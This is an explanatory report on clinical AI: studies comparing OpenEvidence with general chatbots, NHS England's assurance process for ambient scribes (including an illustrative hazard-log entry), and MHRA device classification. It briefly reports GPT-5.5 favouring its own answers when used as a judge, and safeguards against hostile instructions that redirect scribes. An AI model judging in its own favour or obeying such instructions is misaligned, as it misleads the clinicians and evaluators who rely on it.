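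OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. Its main scientific objection was that the general models' training data may have included the public tests and their answers, which are available online. The peer reviewers had raised the same concern. It is a strong objection to the results on the 500 benchmark questions, but a much weaker one to the results on the 100 real queries, which two outside experts told Spichak were the most convincing part of the study. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, also noted that general models are more fluent and conversational, which gives them an advantage when physicians judge answers as a whole. UpToDate's owner objected that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce the result because the researchers had released only example questions.

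OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. If true, the allegation would be a reason to repeat the comparison, but it would not show which answers were wrong.

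A second comparison reached the opposite result within weeks. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without knowing which tool had produced each one. The 620 questions were ones that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly broke even, and GPT-5.5's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 21 points. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, source quality and ease of verification.

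OpenEvidence helped to plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the physicians. The authors have no affiliation with the company, fixed their analysis in advance and released the questions, answers and ratings, which partly addresses the concern about its involvement. The low response rate is another weakness, since only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed completed the survey. However, OpenEvidence still led by 23 points among physicians without an account.

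The size of OpenEvidence's lead also depends on how wins are counted. In direct comparisons with GPT-5.5, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer for accuracy 45% of the time and GPT-5.5's 15% of the time, leaving 40% as ties. Counting only answers that physicians found "much better" reduced OpenEvidence's overall lead on accuracy from 25 points to 10. Answer length may also have affected the results. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and its deficit on accuracy disappeared when its answer was longer.

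The two studies may both be right. Feng and colleagues point out that the NYU questions came from the hospital's own version of ChatGPT, whereas theirs came from OpenEvidence. Each kind of product did best on questions from people who had chosen to use it, perhaps because clinicians take different problems to different tools. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research centre and took no part in either study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. Feng's team also found that AI judges gave rankings quite unlike the physicians', and that GPT-5.5, as a judge, favoured its own answers. This is another reason to give little weight to the part of the NYU study that relied on AI judges.

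The four specialised tools tested in *First, do NOHARM* outperformed the general models on harm, but specialised tools share many of the failures above. The review of 11 OpenEvidence studies found no fabricated citations, but it did find cases where the tool misinterpreted a real source it cited. It also found that the tool often reinforced the clinician's existing plan and seldom changed it, which offers little protection when that plan is wrong. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study in which OpenEvidence's errors about medicines included a dangerously high dose.

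Doximity, which competes with OpenEvidence, made dosing a selling point in October 2026. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company released research in which its new dose-checking tool, DoseCheck, beat general models that the company described as full of errors. *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026) describes the tool's launch as part of Doximity's effort to compete on reliability. The claim is plausible, because software that checks a dose against a reference has an advantage over a model that relies on memory. But Doximity ran the test and sells the tool that performed best, so the result is a reason for independent testing of dosing answers, with questions that Doximity did not choose.

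Both comparisons tested an older version of OpenEvidence. In September 2026 the company introduced three new models for clinicians, as Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. The perfect score was on MedQA, one of the two tests whose use the company had attacked in June. MedQA asks multiple-choice questions in the style of a licensing exam, so a tool with a perfect score could still leave the allergy out of a referral letter.

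## What hospitals check before approving a tool

A hospital that buys an AI scribe has to judge in advance how the tool could get a note wrong and how that could harm a patient. *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, from England's National Health Service (NHS), sets out this work in unusual detail, including the documents a hospital needs and the people who should be involved. NHS England published the third version on 29 July 2026.

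When the cardiology department of an English hospital asks for an ambient scribe to draft its clinic letters, the request usually comes with a business case. HTN's *A deep dive into ambient scribe technology in NHS trusts* (2025) reports that Royal Devon, an NHS trust, piloted several products, set its prerequisites and then bought Tortus through G-Cloud, a government catalogue of cloud services. The trust based its business case on productivity, using figures from the US and from Tortus itself. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* notes that a national planning framework also directs hospitals to deploy ambient voice technology "at pace".

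Before anyone can assess the risks, the hospital has to find out what the product does. NHS England suggests asking the supplier whether the transcript shows who said what, whether the doctor can correct it, and whether the screen recommends treatments or next steps. The answers determine which hazards the hospital has to consider. A scribe that confuses speakers can put a mother's illness into her child's history. One that recommends treatment may count as a medical device, and the UK regulator issued new guidance on that question in July 2026. NHS England also treats a link to the patient record system as essential, partly because staff who copy text by hand can paste it into the wrong patient's record.

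### The supplier's file and the hospital's safety case

Two clinical safety standards apply in England, whether or not the scribe is a medical device. DCB0129 requires the supplier to produce a clinical safety case, and DCB0160 requires the same of the organisation that deploys the product. A safety case is a documented argument, with a hazard log, that a health IT system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol, contrasts safety cases with compliance checks, in which a product counts as safe if it meets set technical standards. The writer of a safety case has to show that they have understood and dealt with the relevant risks.

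The supplier can reuse one DCB0129 safety case for every customer, but each hospital has to write its own DCB0160 safety case because the risk depends partly on where and how staff use the product. For example, an allergy missing from a clinic letter is less dangerous if the prescribing system keeps its own allergy list than if a colleague would check only the letter.

A Clinical Safety Officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, leads the hospital's part. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* says the job includes holding hazard workshops, reviewing the safety documents and judging whether the evidence shows that each risk has been reduced or accepted. For the cardiology scribe, the officer might ask doctors, secretaries and IT staff to work through a clinic and list what could go wrong with a letter. The officer then compares the list with the supplier's file,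 adds local controls and decides whether to sign off the remaining risk.

No hospital seems to have published its hazard log for a scribe, and in January 2026 NHS England still listed example logs among the documents it planned to issue. I therefore made up the entry below for the cardiology clinic. Its severity and likelihood categories come from the NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, which includes a safety case report for referrals from the NHS telephone advice line.

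| Field | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The clinic letter omits a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned |
| Causes | The model drops a passing remark; speech recognition misses it; the template has no allergy heading |
| Possible harm | A colleague relies on the letter and prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a fatal reaction |
| Severity | Major (death of a single patient) |
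| Initial likelihood | Medium (possible) |
| Initial risk | 3 out of 5: undesirable, and acceptable only if further reduction is impractical |
| Controls | Allergy heading in every template; allergy warning in the prescribing system; doctor reviews each letter before saving it; monthly audit of a sample |
| Remaining likelihood | Very low (negligible or nearly so) |
| Remaining risk | 2 out of 5: acceptable if further reduction is impractical or would cost more than it is worth |

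The severity score stays the same because none of the controls makes an allergic reaction milder. The overall score is lower because the reaction is judged less likely, and some controls support that judgement better than others. An allergy heading prompts the model to cover allergies, but the model may write "none known" when nobody said so. The prescribing warning doesn't depend on the scribe, but it works only if someone has already entered the allergy. A doctor reviewing the letter has to remember that an allergy was mentioned if the letter omits it. The audit may reveal a pattern of omissions, but probably too late for the first patient affected.

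Another officer could reasonably score the same hazard differently. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* (2025) reports that entries under "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" vary enormously between organisations, and that the standard doesn't define existing controls. If one hospital treats the doctor's review as an existing control and another treats it as a new one, their starting scores for the same product will differ. Scores from different hospitals are therefore a poor basis for comparing scribes.

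### Technical criteria and patient data

The hospital also asks the supplier to complete a Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) form, which covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability, and usability and accessibility. The clinical safety section includes the DCB0129 file. Specialists at the hospital, such as the data protection officer and the chief information security officer, are each responsible for checking the section in their field. NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* describes a new form, introduced in February 2026, with 25% fewer questions. Suppliers have to keep a form for each version of their product, and hospitals should carry out the assessment even for a free trial.

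In June 2026, NHS England's *How Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) works* still excluded software "sold for a general purpose that happens to be used in healthcare settings". NHS England gives human resources and finance systems as examples. A general chatbot is harder to classify. It was not designed for health care, which suggests that it falls outside the criteria, but asking it about a patient is very different from using a payroll system. The safety standards are broader and cover products that provide electronic information for health and social care purposes. A hospital that buys a general chatbot for clinical work could therefore need a DCB0160 safety case for a product whose maker has never written a DCB0129 file.

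A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) covers the recording and the text. The hospital records what personal data the scribe collects, its legal basis for using them, where the supplier stores them and who can see them. It then lists the risks to patients' privacy and how it will reduce them. Patients don't have to give explicit consent to the use of a scribe in their own care, but the hospital has to be open about using one, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026).

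Suppliers draft much of this paperwork. Accurx's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Template* has the key parts filled in for the company's scribe, although Accurx reminds customers that they must complete the assessment themselves. Concentric Health, which sells software for recording patients' consent to treatment, offers a similar template for the hospital's safety report, the *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*. Templates save time and the supplier knows its product best, but a hospital that barely edits a template is mostly relying on the supplier's view of the risks.

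An AI scribe that handles data perfectly can pass a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) even if it writes bad letters. Protecting privacy can even make errors harder to check. Deleting the audio after a day limits the damage from a data breach, but an auditor who finds no allergy in a letter a month later can't check whether the patient mentioned one.

### The contract and staff training

The hospital learns about changes to the model mainly through its contract. On the day Version 3 came out, NHS England and the medicines and devices regulator wrote to hospital leaders about what their boards should have in place. The letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), asks for contracts that let the hospital monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes in functionality, "including at AI model update milestones". For those terms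 to be useful, the cardiology department would want advance notice of a new model, time to rerun its own tests and the right to delay the change, but the letter doesn't go into that detail. An uptime target, such as NHS England's example of 99.9%, doesn't cover whether the tool's letters are accurate.

A contract can also divide the cost of a mistake, but NHS England warns that a hospital may remain liable to the patient because it can't delegate its duty of care.

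Training covers practical matters such as where to put the microphone and how to dictate clearly, along with the duty to review every draft. Staff may need retraining after an update. Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, had clinicians design the templates for its scribe, according to its *Ambient voice technology AI scribe FAQs*. The hospital completed its governance and safety checks, then ran a trial before making the tool part of routine care.

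### The supplier registry and the limit on pilots

To spare hospitals from each collecting the same documents from the same suppliers, NHS England launched the AVT Supplier Registry in January 2026, a national list of companies that have declared their scribes meet its requirements. It began with 19 suppliers, according to HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* (2026), and had grown to 30 by 8 October. Alec Price-Forbes, the national chief clinical information officer, called it a "tactical response" to the use of ambient voice technology in the NHS, according to Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*.

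NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025) asks suppliers for a completed DTAC assessment, evidence of benefit in the NHS, prices, a form on links to record systems, a signed declaration and a document explaining how they deal with the model's accuracy, limits and bias. Suppliers also record a demonstration of up to three minutes for each capability. Staff at a procurement hub check that the application is complete and give feedback on the videos. The notice doesn't provide for running the scribe on test consultations, so a supplier could join the registry without anyone at the hub counting the errors in the scribe's notes.

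NHS England endorses none of the suppliers on the registry, and its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* page states that "all assurance and decision-making" rests with the local organisation. But in PharmiWeb's *Healthcare leaders welcome new national registry for AI note taking tools* (2026), the policy director of the NHS Confederation, which represents health service organisations, welcomed tools that leaders "can be sure comply with clinical safety and data standards". The registry's completeness check can't justify that much confidence. The registry is useful mainly because it lets a safety officer start with the supplier's evidence.

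The department may want to try the scribe before buying it. NHS England allows pilots of up to four months, provided that nobody uses them to get round the rules. The supplier must still comply during a pilot, and the hospital should consult its integrated care board before starting one. The time limit can stop a free trial from continuing indefinitely and the scribe from becoming part of a clinic's routine before anyone has assessed it, but only if someone responsible knows about the trial.

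### How often hospitals complete the work

Many hospitals have not done this work for the software they already run. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) reports 204 responses to freedom of information requests sent to 239 NHS organisations in England in early 2025. Among the deployed technologies for which organisations gave assurance data, 17.3% had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had no documented assurance. In the median hospital trust, about a quarter of technologies were fully assured.

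The figures cover all digital technology and predate the registry, so they don't show how many scribes lack a safety case. Missing paperwork doesn't prove that a system is dangerous, but it does mean that hospitals often approve tools with much less checking than the formal process requires.

Weak enforcement is part of the reason. Oskrochi and colleagues found no central mechanism for monitoring compliance. They describe the standards as legal requirements, but health bodies currently only have to "have regard to" them, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Recent legislation allows for a duty to comply, which future revisions of the standards are likely to impose.

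Trusts also have too few safety officers. A follow-up analysis by the same researchers, described in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, found an average of 1.3 full-time-equivalent safety officers per hospital trust. The original survey found an average of 107 technologies per trust, or roughly 80 for each full-time officer. Comments from the trusts suggested that the staffing figure overstated capacity, because officers usually had other duties as well. An officer with that workload is unlikely to have time to check the scribe's letters against recordings.

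### Use that never reaches the committee

All of these checks begin when an organisation plans to buy, pilot or deploy something, so a chatbot on a cardiologist's own phone never triggers them. NHS England states in Version 3 that its guidance is not written for staff who use tools without their organisation's oversight. The guidance lists such use among the risks hospitals should consider, but the work it sets out concerns the product the hospital is adopting.

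In *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, NHS England separately tells individual staff to check whether their organisation has approved a product before they use it, and to ask the relevant people if there is no policy. Staff are therefore responsible for the first step, although they have the most to gain from skipping it.

The cardiology department could write its own hazard-log entry for unapproved use, with a cause such as "approved scribe unavailable in evening clinics". That would at least lead the department to ask why staff might use an unapproved tool. But the officer couldn't assess how that tool behaves without knowing which one it is.

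### A fixed safety case for a changing model

A safety case describes a system at a particular time. The standards require the supplier and the hospital to reconsider the risks when a product changes, and DTAC has a separate form for each version. This works well if the supplier announces version 4.2 and lists the changes, but badly if the company that provides the underlying model alters it and the scribe keeps the same version number.

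The current versions of both standards date from 2018, before today's scribes existed. In its review, NHS England acknowledges that AI and ambient voice technologies bring new kinds of risk that the standards "do not adequately address". It also notes that developers now release small changes continually instead of building a system in one long sequence. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

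Reopening the whole safety case for every small change would be impractical. A hospital could instead keep a fixed set of test consultations, run them through the scribe after each announced change, and reopen the case if errors increase. This check would miss unannounced updates unless the hospital also repeated the tests on a schedule.

### Clinician review as the main control

The easiest control to write into a hazard log is "clinician reviews output before saving". It costs the supplier nothing, applies to every hazard and matches what NHS England tells hospitals to require. It also assumes that clinicians will catch the tool's errors, and somebody should test that assumption. The Medical Republic's *The 10% nobody is counting* gives an example in which clinicians spot nine in ten hallucinations. The safety case then depends on an untested assumption that the tenth is "rare, mild, and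 won't matter".

If a hospital produces 100,000 scribed notes a year and one in 1,000 omits an allergy, 100 notes will have omissions. If doctors catch 90% of them, 10 remain in the record, and if they catch half, 50 do. An officer who has measured neither rate could write "very low" in both cases. The difference matters because an unrecorded allergy can put a patient at immediate and significant risk, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning.

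Review is still worthwhile because it will catch some errors that no software check would. But the hazard log should state how many errors reviewers are expected to catch and where that number comes from. If the number is a guess, the officer should not use it to lower a major hazard's rating from medium to very low.

### Templates and instructions that staff write

A hospital that buys an AI scribe may let its staff add their own templates. Cardiologists might write one for heart failure clinics that tells the model to keep letters under 200 words and list next steps. The supplier's accuracy figures don't necessarily apply to this template, because the supplier tested only its own. The word limit could cause the model to omit an allergy, and the instruction to list next steps could lead it to invent some that nobody discussed. Tests by Asgari and colleagues showed how much changing the instructions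 alone can raise the error rate.

NHS England warns that free-text instructions can lead a scribe to produce output beyond its intended purpose, even when the user doesn't intend it, and it expects suppliers to build in safeguards. These mainly aim to stop a scribe from suggesting diagnoses or treatment, but a badly worded template can stay within the intended purpose and still produce letters that leave out important facts. Hospitals could treat a new template as a change to the product, test it on a few dozen recorded consultations and let only named staff publish it to colleagues.

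### The American route

The United States has no equivalent of DCB0160. Many large hospitals send AI tools to a committee of clinicians, lawyers, and security and data specialists, but each hospital decides what evidence its committee asks for. One committee may test an AI scribe on consultations with the hospital's own patients, while another may rely on the vendor's presentation.

The firmest legal requirement concerns privacy. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital needs a business associate agreement before an outside company handles identifiable patient information on its behalf. The agreement limits what the company may do with the information and requires it to protect the data and report breaches, but like a DPIA, it offers little protection against invented findings. A doctor who pastes a named patient's history into a personal chatbot account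 has usually sent it to a company that has no such agreement with the hospital. If she properly removes the identifying details first, the agreement isn't needed, but the chatbot's advice is just as likely to be wrong.

Voluntary guidance fills some of the gap. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance on using AI responsibly. Its seven elements include governance policies, privacy, data security, staff training, and the assessment of risk and bias. Two others, monitoring tools in use and reporting safety events confidentially, apply after purchase. The guidance covers more than a HIPAA agreement does, but it doesn't require a hazard log in which an officer must name and score hazards such as an omitted allergy.

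Slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, describe such safeguards failing in practice. According to the slides, hospitals promise to validate tools before deployment but instead rely on "vendor data on vendor-selected populations", and governance committees have far more tools to review than they can handle. The slides are a critic's summary, not a survey, so they don't establish how common these failings are, but the complaint about capacity resembles the English evidence on safety officers.

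### Whether heavy approval drives staff to unapproved tools

Some people argue that the approval process itself causes unapproved use. A doctor can install an AI scribe in minutes, whereas a hospital may need months to gather the documents, hold the workshops and negotiate the contract. On this view, a stricter process can make patients less safe because it prolongs the time in which doctors have only unvetted scribes to use.

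The argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by comparing unapproved use between hospitals with fast and slow approval, so the evidence is indirect. Petersson and colleagues concluded that Swedish doctors turned to general chatbots mainly because they lacked approved tools, and the shortage of safety officers in England makes long queues likely. Tandem Health (2026), which sells a scribe, says GP practices are "tying themselves in knots" over compliance for scribes while most other digital tools in the NHS lack the basic safety documents. The company has an interest in quicker approval, but its claim about missing documents matches the findings of Oskrochi and colleagues.

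Those same findings also count against the argument. If 70% of deployed technologies had no documented assurance, safety paperwork can't have held up most of them. And much of the unapproved use in British general practice seems to occur where employers have set no rule, which would be surprising if strict approval were the main cause. Slow approval probably explains some unapproved use, particularly where staff know that a request is stuck in a queue, but there is little reason to think it explains most of it.

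Supporters of faster approval make a better argument about what a scribe should be compared with. At a roundtable described in Health Innovation Network's *Ambient voice technology transitioning from early enthusiasm to business as usual benefits*, one participant asked how often anyone audits human-written notes for accuracy. Doctors' notes contain errors and omissions too, so a hospital that delays a scribe until it is nearly perfect may be keeping something worse. Auditing a sample of both kinds of notes before the pilot begins would show whether it is, and would also give the safety officer real numbers for the hazard log.

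Approval could be faster without being less rigorous. Focus groups in NHS England's review of the standards widely supported matching the requirements to the level of risk, and the paper that reported the safety officer figures calls for centralised assessment combined with local risk management. A national team could test each scribe on the same recorded consultations, repeat the tests when the model changes and publish the error counts. The cardiology department's safety officer would then have time to check the heart failure template and whether the prescribing system warns about penicillin.

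## When a scribe or chatbot counts as a medical device

England's clinical safety standards cover a scribe whether or not it is a medical device. If it is one, the manufacturer has further legal duties that begin before the product goes on sale. In Great Britain the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces these duties under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which classify products by the purpose the manufacturer states.

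### The test, step by step

Deciding whether a product is a medical device starts with establishing its intended purpose from the manufacturer's claims, including those on its website, in sales presentations and in online adverts. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) applies this test to scribes. Neither the technology inside a product nor its use in a hospital determines whether it is a medical device. A software-generated summary of a meeting between clinical experts may be valuable for a patient's treatment, but the MHRA doesn't regard documenting a meeting as a medical purpose.

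The next question is whether the software has a medical purpose, which for software that produces text means diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease. Software that only supplies reference information may fall outside the definition, because the clinician still relies on her own knowledge. A disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" has no effect if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

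A product that passes both steps is a medical device and needs a risk class: I (the lowest), IIa, IIb or III. The most important rules for scribes are Rules 10 and 12. Rule 10 puts a device in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis". According to the MHRA, this covers software that makes a diagnosis by itself or provides decisive information for one, and software whose maker claims it can support a clinician's diagnostic work. A scribe that estimates the probability of a disease from the consultation would be covered, for example, if its maker means doctors to rely on the estimate when choosing treatment. Rule 12 puts most other software devices in Class I.

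The class determines who must certify the device. From Class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a certificate from an independent organisation, known as an approved body in Great Britain and a notified body in the EU. For Class I, the manufacturer declares that its own product complies and registers it with the MHRA.

The user's purpose doesn't affect any of these steps. A doctor who asks a general chatbot what could explain her patient's blood results has a medical purpose, but she isn't the manufacturer. This approach suits equipment with one main use, since a company can hardly sell a surgical laser without saying what it is for. A general-purpose model has so many uses that its maker can sell it without mentioning a medical one.

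### How England's position changed

NHS England published its first guidance on ambient scribes on 27 April 2025. *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, a law firm's summary by Sinclair McAusland, explained that a scribe would be a device if it produced summaries for a medical purpose. *MHRA Ambient Voice Technology Guidance 2026* (York, 2026) describes a broader rule that covered any processing beyond simple transcription. York, who works for a consultancy that helps suppliers register devices, complains that NHS England had strayed into the MHRA's remit and gave suppliers no warning, so that tools the NHS had used for years became non-compliant overnight.

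NHS England's Alec Price-Forbes then issued a firmer instruction in a letter, which Pharmacy Business' *NHS warns doctors against use of unapproved AI software* dates to 9 June 2025. Any scribe that generated summaries now needed at least Class I status. NHS England required Class IIa for tools that generated diagnoses or management plans, according to a news report reproduced by Patient Safety Learning.

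The letter also addressed one of the main ways unapproved tools reach patients. Price-Forbes warned that individuals and organisations were using non-compliant scribes through free trials or by commissioning them directly, according to The Medical Republic's *NHS drops 'medical device' bomb on AI scribes in UK*. NHS England added that the local trust, GP practice or individual clinician would be liable for using them, Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt 'safety risk' AI projects* (2025) reports.

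A GP who wanted to comply with the letter had to find out whether her scribe was registered. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint on the scribes available to UK clinicians in November 2025, reports that clinicians lack support in verifying a product's regulatory status.

NHS England also included the requirement in its plans for the supplier registry, telling applicants in a notice of 29 October 2025 that they had to hold Class I status. The MHRA undercut that condition on 29 July 2026, about six months after the registry opened. It announced that a product doesn't count as a device if its maker intends it solely to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes, with a clinician reviewing the result. Its chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, said the aim was to remove ambiguity, according to HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status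 of ambient voice technologies* (2026).

NHS England adopted the new position the same day, and the registry no longer requires proof of registration from every supplier. The regulations had not changed. Two public bodies had read the same definition and reached opposite conclusions about whether the most common type of scribe was a medical device.

Suppliers that registered because of the earlier rule may now withdraw, but York sees reasons for them to stay registered, such as users' trust and easier sales. Hospitals can therefore expect to find both registered and unregistered scribes that do the same job.

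### Four scribes on either side of the line

The MHRA illustrates its position with nine hypothetical products, five of which aren't medical devices. One of those five, Example 2, is a scribe that summarises a consultation. The clinician reviews the summary and corrects it if necessary before saving it to the record, and the maker doesn't intend the scribe to add suggestions or information beyond what the clinician and patient discussed.

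The scribe in Example 7 works the same way, but it counts as a device because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". The two scribes could use the same model and instructions, in which case they would omit allergies equally often. The manufacturer in Example 7 could in principle avoid device law by rewording its website.

The claim may also affect the risk class. The MHRA doesn't assign one to Example 7, but it reads "direct diagnosis" to include claims that a product supports a clinician's diagnostic work, so there is an argument for Class IIa. Treating the two products differently makes some sense, because a doctor who has read that a scribe guides diagnosis may give its wording more weight than ordinary notes, and the same error could do more harm.

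In Example 6, a manufacturer's labelling describes a tool for summarising consultations and disclaims any clinical suggestions. But users can ask for "generated insights", which include possible diagnoses and treatments, and the sales material promotes this feature. An on-screen warning states that the insights don't replace traditional methods of diagnosis. The MHRA still treats the product as a medical device because the manufacturer designed and advertised a diagnostic feature.

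Example 8 is an agent, meaning software that acts as well as writes. It saves the transcript to the patient's record without review, decides which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them. This is clearly a device, but it differs from Example 2 both in skipping review and in choosing and ordering tests. A scribe that only files ordinary summaries without review is harder to classify. It matches neither Example 8 nor any of the MHRA's non-device examples, which all include review by a clinician.

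Under the rule on clinical codes, a scribe may match codes to conditions that someone named in the consultation and remain outside device law. If its maker intends it to work out a diagnosis that nobody stated, it no longer fits the exemption. Yet a language model can supply an unstated diagnosis even when its maker intended only a summary, as in the earlier example of a note that listed amlodipine as the cause of a patient's swollen ankles.

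### Misuse and unintended output

The MHRA addresses that problem by stating that "user misuse and unintended outputs do not inherently introduce new intended purposes". A summarising scribe therefore doesn't become a diagnostic device if it occasionally suggests a diagnosis or if a user gets it to produce one.

The MHRA expects manufacturers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose, and to reduce the risks from known hazards, such as hallucination, and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. They should reduce these risks first through design, then through other protective measures, and rely on warnings only as a last resort. For example, a scribe could block requests for a diagnosis instead of warning doctors not to make them.

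The best evidence on how well such safeguards work comes from the AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA and manufacturers test regulation on real products. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products, including Tortus's scribe. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) states that about 39% of Tortus's notes from real use contained output beyond the intended purpose when no safeguards were active, compared with 20% when they were.

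One note in five is still a lot, but the figure doesn't show how many of those notes could have harmed anyone. It is also far higher than the rate at which Asgari and colleagues, who worked for Tortus, found guesses about causes in mock notes, so the Airlock test presumably counted a wider range of content. Tortus ran the Airlock tests and analysed the results itself, according to the MHRA's *Phase 2 Candidate Case Studies* (2026). The company has little reason to exaggerate a problem in its own product, but it does have a reason to show that its safeguards help.

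A safeguard meant to stop users from manipulating the model with hostile instructions significantly reduced out-of-scope output in simulated tests. It made no significant difference in real use, because doctors weren't trying to manipulate the model. Another safeguard, which removes invented content, worked in both settings and may account for more of the improvement. A manufacturer that tests only against deliberate misuse could therefore miss most of what happens in an ordinary clinic.

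These results make the word "unintended" somewhat harder to defend, because a maker that sells a scribe knowing that a fifth of its notes go beyond the stated purpose can't claim to be surprised by them. The MHRA has not set a rate at which repeated behaviour would count as evidence of purpose, and perhaps no single rate would suit every type of output. It also says its guidance is not legally binding in itself. The MHRA has no remit over a scribe that isn't a device, so whether such a scribe meets the agency's design expectations depends largely on the maker's goodwill and on what buyers demand.

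### Whether the July 2026 change was right

Supporters of the change argue that regulation should match the risk. *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), from the technology industry's trade association, techUK, describes device status for ordinary scribes as a cautious, interim measure. techUK points out that products remain devices if they diagnose or recommend treatment, and that hospitals may still insist on device status when they buy. It also objects to imposing "identical requirements" on a scribe and a diagnostic imaging algorithm. That objection overstates the burden, because the June 2025 letter asked only for Class I status for summarising scribes, which needs no outside certificate.

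That low bar is a better argument for the change. According to York, suppliers had rushed to produce technical files and quality systems after the 2025 guidance, and NHS leaders and commentators questioned the quality of the work. If registration mainly shows that a company completed its paperwork under pressure, abolishing it removes less assurance than readers might expect from the term "medical device".

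Opponents dispute that summarising is clerical. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* calls scribes "inference machines", because they select which parts of a consultation are important enough to keep. Doctors then base diagnoses and treatment on the result. The college also objects that similar products could differ in status depending on how companies market them, as happens in Examples 2 and 7. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who say the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products that nobody has trained them to assess.

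The college is right about summarising. Most of the major errors in the tests by Asgari and colleagues were omissions, and a scribe can omit an allergy while working within its stated purpose. The MHRA's test for whether a scribe is a device is whether its maker intends it to add something to the consultation, so the test doesn't cover what a summary leaves out. But Class I status wouldn't have required anyone outside the company to count omissions either. The clearest loss is that makers of exempt scribes no longer have a device manufacturer's legal duties to monitor the product in use and report serious incidents.

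The college also worries that the decision will leave the NHS with scribes that can't connect to other systems. This is less convincing, because NHS England told hospitals in its letter of 29 July to buy scribes that can connect to the patient record, whatever their regulatory status.

Anne Kinderlerer, the college's digital health lead, warned that under-regulating now could lead to much tighter rules later if failures damage confidence. Her concern is reasonable, though a failure involving a self-certified scribe could have damaged confidence about as much.

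### A general chatbot asked for a differential diagnosis

Suppose a doctor tells a general chatbot about a 58-year-old man with weight loss, night sweats and anaemia, and asks for a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain his symptoms. The chatbot replies with lymphoma, tuberculosis and several other possibilities in order of likelihood. This is much like the output of the MHRA's Example 9, a medical device that analyses a doctor's dictation and the patient's test results and suggests diagnoses for the doctor to review.

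The chatbot probably isn't a medical device. The MHRA's guidance concerns scribes, but the definition of a device is the same for all software, so the test starts with what the chatbot's maker claims. If the maker presents it as an assistant for writing, coding and general questions, it has no medical purpose and so needs no risk class or certificate, even if thousands of doctors ask it the same kind of question every day.

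The answer could change if the maker promoted the chatbot for clinical work. An advert showing a doctor using it to reach a diagnosis would be evidence of a medical purpose, even if the terms of service disclaimed one. The MHRA also tells manufacturers to consider what a reasonable user would expect from a product's design and presentation. A mode for clinicians that asks for symptoms and test results would be hard to present as a general writing aid.

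A start-up that puts the same model inside an app and sells it as a diagnostic assistant becomes the manufacturer of a medical device. A clinician-only answer tool is harder to classify, because it resembles a reference book when it summarises a guideline but looks more like Example 9 when it suggests a diagnosis from one patient's details.

In February 2026 the AI Airlock asked regulators, clinicians, companies and patient representatives when AI tools should count as medical devices. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records their views, which aren't agency policy. The delegates thought that a product's actual functions and risks should decide its status, whatever its maker states. They also thought that an AI model that outputs "You have this disease" is probably acting as a device, whereas "You may have this disease" leaves the decision to the user.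 General chatbots often use the second wording, so many of them wouldn't count as devices under a test based on phrasing, even though an anxious or hurried reader may not notice the difference.

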